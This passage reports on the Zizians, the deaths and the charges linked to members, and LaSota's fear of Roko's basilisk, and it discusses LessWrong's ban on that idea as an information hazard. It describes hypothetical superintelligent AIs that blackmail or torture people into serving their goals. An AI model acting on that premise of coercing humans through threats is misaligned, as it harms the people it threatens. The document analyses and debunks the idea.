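Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for a small, loosely connected group around Ziz LaSota, whom the authorities describe as its apparent leader. WHYY's February 2026 overview, *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, describes them as young, highly intelligent computer scientists who appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI.

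The New York Times reported in 2025 that LaSota was preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. It quoted her blog, where she wrote that she came to think the unfriendly AIs would all form a coalition and torture her "until the end of the universe" unless she gave up her efforts to save the world.

Roko's AI punishes people for doing too little to protect the future, whereas LaSota was afraid of hostile AIs that would punish her for trying. A coalition of all such AIs would agree on what it wanted, so she couldn't dismiss it by imagining a rival with the opposite demand. But she had no way of knowing its real policy, or whether it would ever exist. Her fear also assumed that her efforts mattered a great deal, since hostile AIs would gain nothing by deterring someone who couldn't affect them.

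Neither the sentence from LaSota's blog nor WHYY's overview supports the explanation that the group became violent because it took the refusal of blackmail to an extreme and came to treat every concession as an invitation to further threats. The sentence describes fear of a threat, not a decision to ignore one, and the overview mentions beliefs about AI but not decision theory. Yudkowsky also advised LessWrong's readers simply to ignore acausal blackmail, which gives them no reason to attack anyone.

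The table shows the six deaths and the reported charges.

| Death | Charges | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, a member of the group, during an attack on the landlord Curtis Lind in California, 2022 | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham face charges over the attack | Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty |
| Richard and Rita Zajko, at home in Pennsylvania, 31 December 2022 | Their daughter Michelle Zajko faces two counts of first-degree murder, as well as conspiracy and burglary charges | She denied killing them before prosecutors charged her |
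| Curtis Lind, in California, 17 January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder faces a first-degree murder charge | He has pleaded not guilty |
| David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, in Vermont, 20 January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut faces a murder charge | She has pleaded not guilty |
| Felix Bauckholt, Youngblut's companion, in the same shootout | None reported; another agent killed Bauckholt | |

The latest reports on these cases mention no conviction over any of the deaths, though those on the California cases date from February 2026 or earlier. The source for Snyder's plea is Lacy's *A Zizian follower pleads not guilty to murdering Vallejo landlord*, an article in a small newsletter that cites the San Francisco Chronicle for its account of the hearing.

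Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Zajko in June 2026. The district attorney, Tanner Rouse, said he was certain that she "was in the home and arranged for the death of her parents", as Keays (2026) reported in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*. He said she hadn't acted alone, but that he didn't know who her co-conspirators were. In an earlier letter quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Zajko wrote, "I did not murder my parents", and "My friends and I aren't a murder cult and haven't murdered 6 people."

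Youngblut could face the death penalty. In July 2026, her lawyer argued that there were "reasons to question the accuracy and forthrightness" of what law enforcement officers had said about the shooting (Keays 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). At a hearing in September, the judge said she was worried that the prosecution was sharing its evidence too slowly, and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

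Police arrested LaSota, Zajko and a third member, Daniel Blank, in Maryland in February 2025, after a landowner found them living in trucks. All three face Maryland state charges that include possessing LSD with intent to deliver it, gun offences, trespassing and hindering a police officer. The court postponed their trial to June 2026 after Zajko changed lawyers. Blank's lawyer has tried to distance him from the others, and the court released Blank on bail in February, according to the Star Tribune.

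Zajko also faces a federal charge of lying to a gun dealer in Vermont, and the authorities accuse her of supplying the guns in the shootout there. LaSota faces a separate federal charge of being an armed fugitive. The Banner reported that she pleaded not guilty. In March 2026, a judge ordered an evaluation of her competence to stand trial, according to the Associated Press. In November, Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she would represent herself. None of the reported charges against LaSota or Blank is for a killing.

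The record therefore supports a link between these ideas and LaSota's fears, but not between her fears and the deaths. Even if prosecutors prove every charge, we still wouldn't know whether the people who killed Lind, Maland or the Zajkos ever thought about acausal threats. Many people have read about the basilisk or believe that AI will decide humanity's future, and hardly any of them have hurt anyone.

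### Feeling pivotal and feeling watched

Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, discussed the group with The New York Times. She said some people think AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody, and that this is "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics".

A belief in one's own importance can be hard to live with. Suppose a woman thinks that a year of her work has a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion lives. On average she saves 8,000 lives a year, or about 22 a day, so taking a day off seems to let 22 people die. Seeing her family or sleeping properly may start to look selfish. If the true chance is one in a billion, a day of her work saves about a fiftieth of a life. Nobody can estimate such chances to within a factor of 1,000, so she may be making herself miserable over what is largely a guess.

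Someone who believes that a superintelligence might punish her may be afraid even to look for mistakes in the argument, because Roko's AI would punish only people who had thought about it. Yudkowsky was somewhat wary himself, although he considered the argument wrong. When he explained an important objection in 2014, he said he was reluctant because somebody might find a way round it, and he kept other objections to himself. The worried questioner on LessWrong warned people to be careful about reading the replies, because answering the objections might mean arguing that a basilisk could work. People usually drop a bad idea after talking it over with others, which they can't do if they are afraid to discuss it.

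### Should people restrict discussion?

Yudkowsky's case for the ban didn't require Roko's argument to be plausible. If an idea frightens a few people and helps nobody, removing it does little harm. Readers also can't choose to forget the idea once they know it.

This one episode doesn't show that censorship always backfires, because, as a LessWrong commenter pointed out, we don't hear about the cases where it works. He gave the example of a technology forum on Reddit, where a bot removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. But Yudkowsky deleted a post that people had already read, and he did it in public while berating its author. Bostrom has observed that with information hazards "the best response is no response" in many cases, and this was probably one of them. Without the ban, Roko's dense post about quantum lotteries might have been forgotten.

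The case for secrecy is stronger for some other information hazards. Nerve agent instructions work whether or not anyone believes in them, and explaining the chemistry to more people doesn't reduce the danger. The basilisk harms people through their belief in it, so a good reply can undo some of the harm, but a ban on the subject removes the replies too. By 2014, anyone who read about the basilisk in Slate and went to LessWrong for help would have found very little. A ban would also hinder research on how AIs should respond to threats, which has to discuss threats in some detail.

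Yudkowsky was still right that there is no benefit in inventing more frightening versions or sending them to friends who are prone to anxiety. When LessWrong ended its ban in 2015, it published an explanation of Roko's argument together with the objections to it, but moderators could still delete particularly bad discussions.
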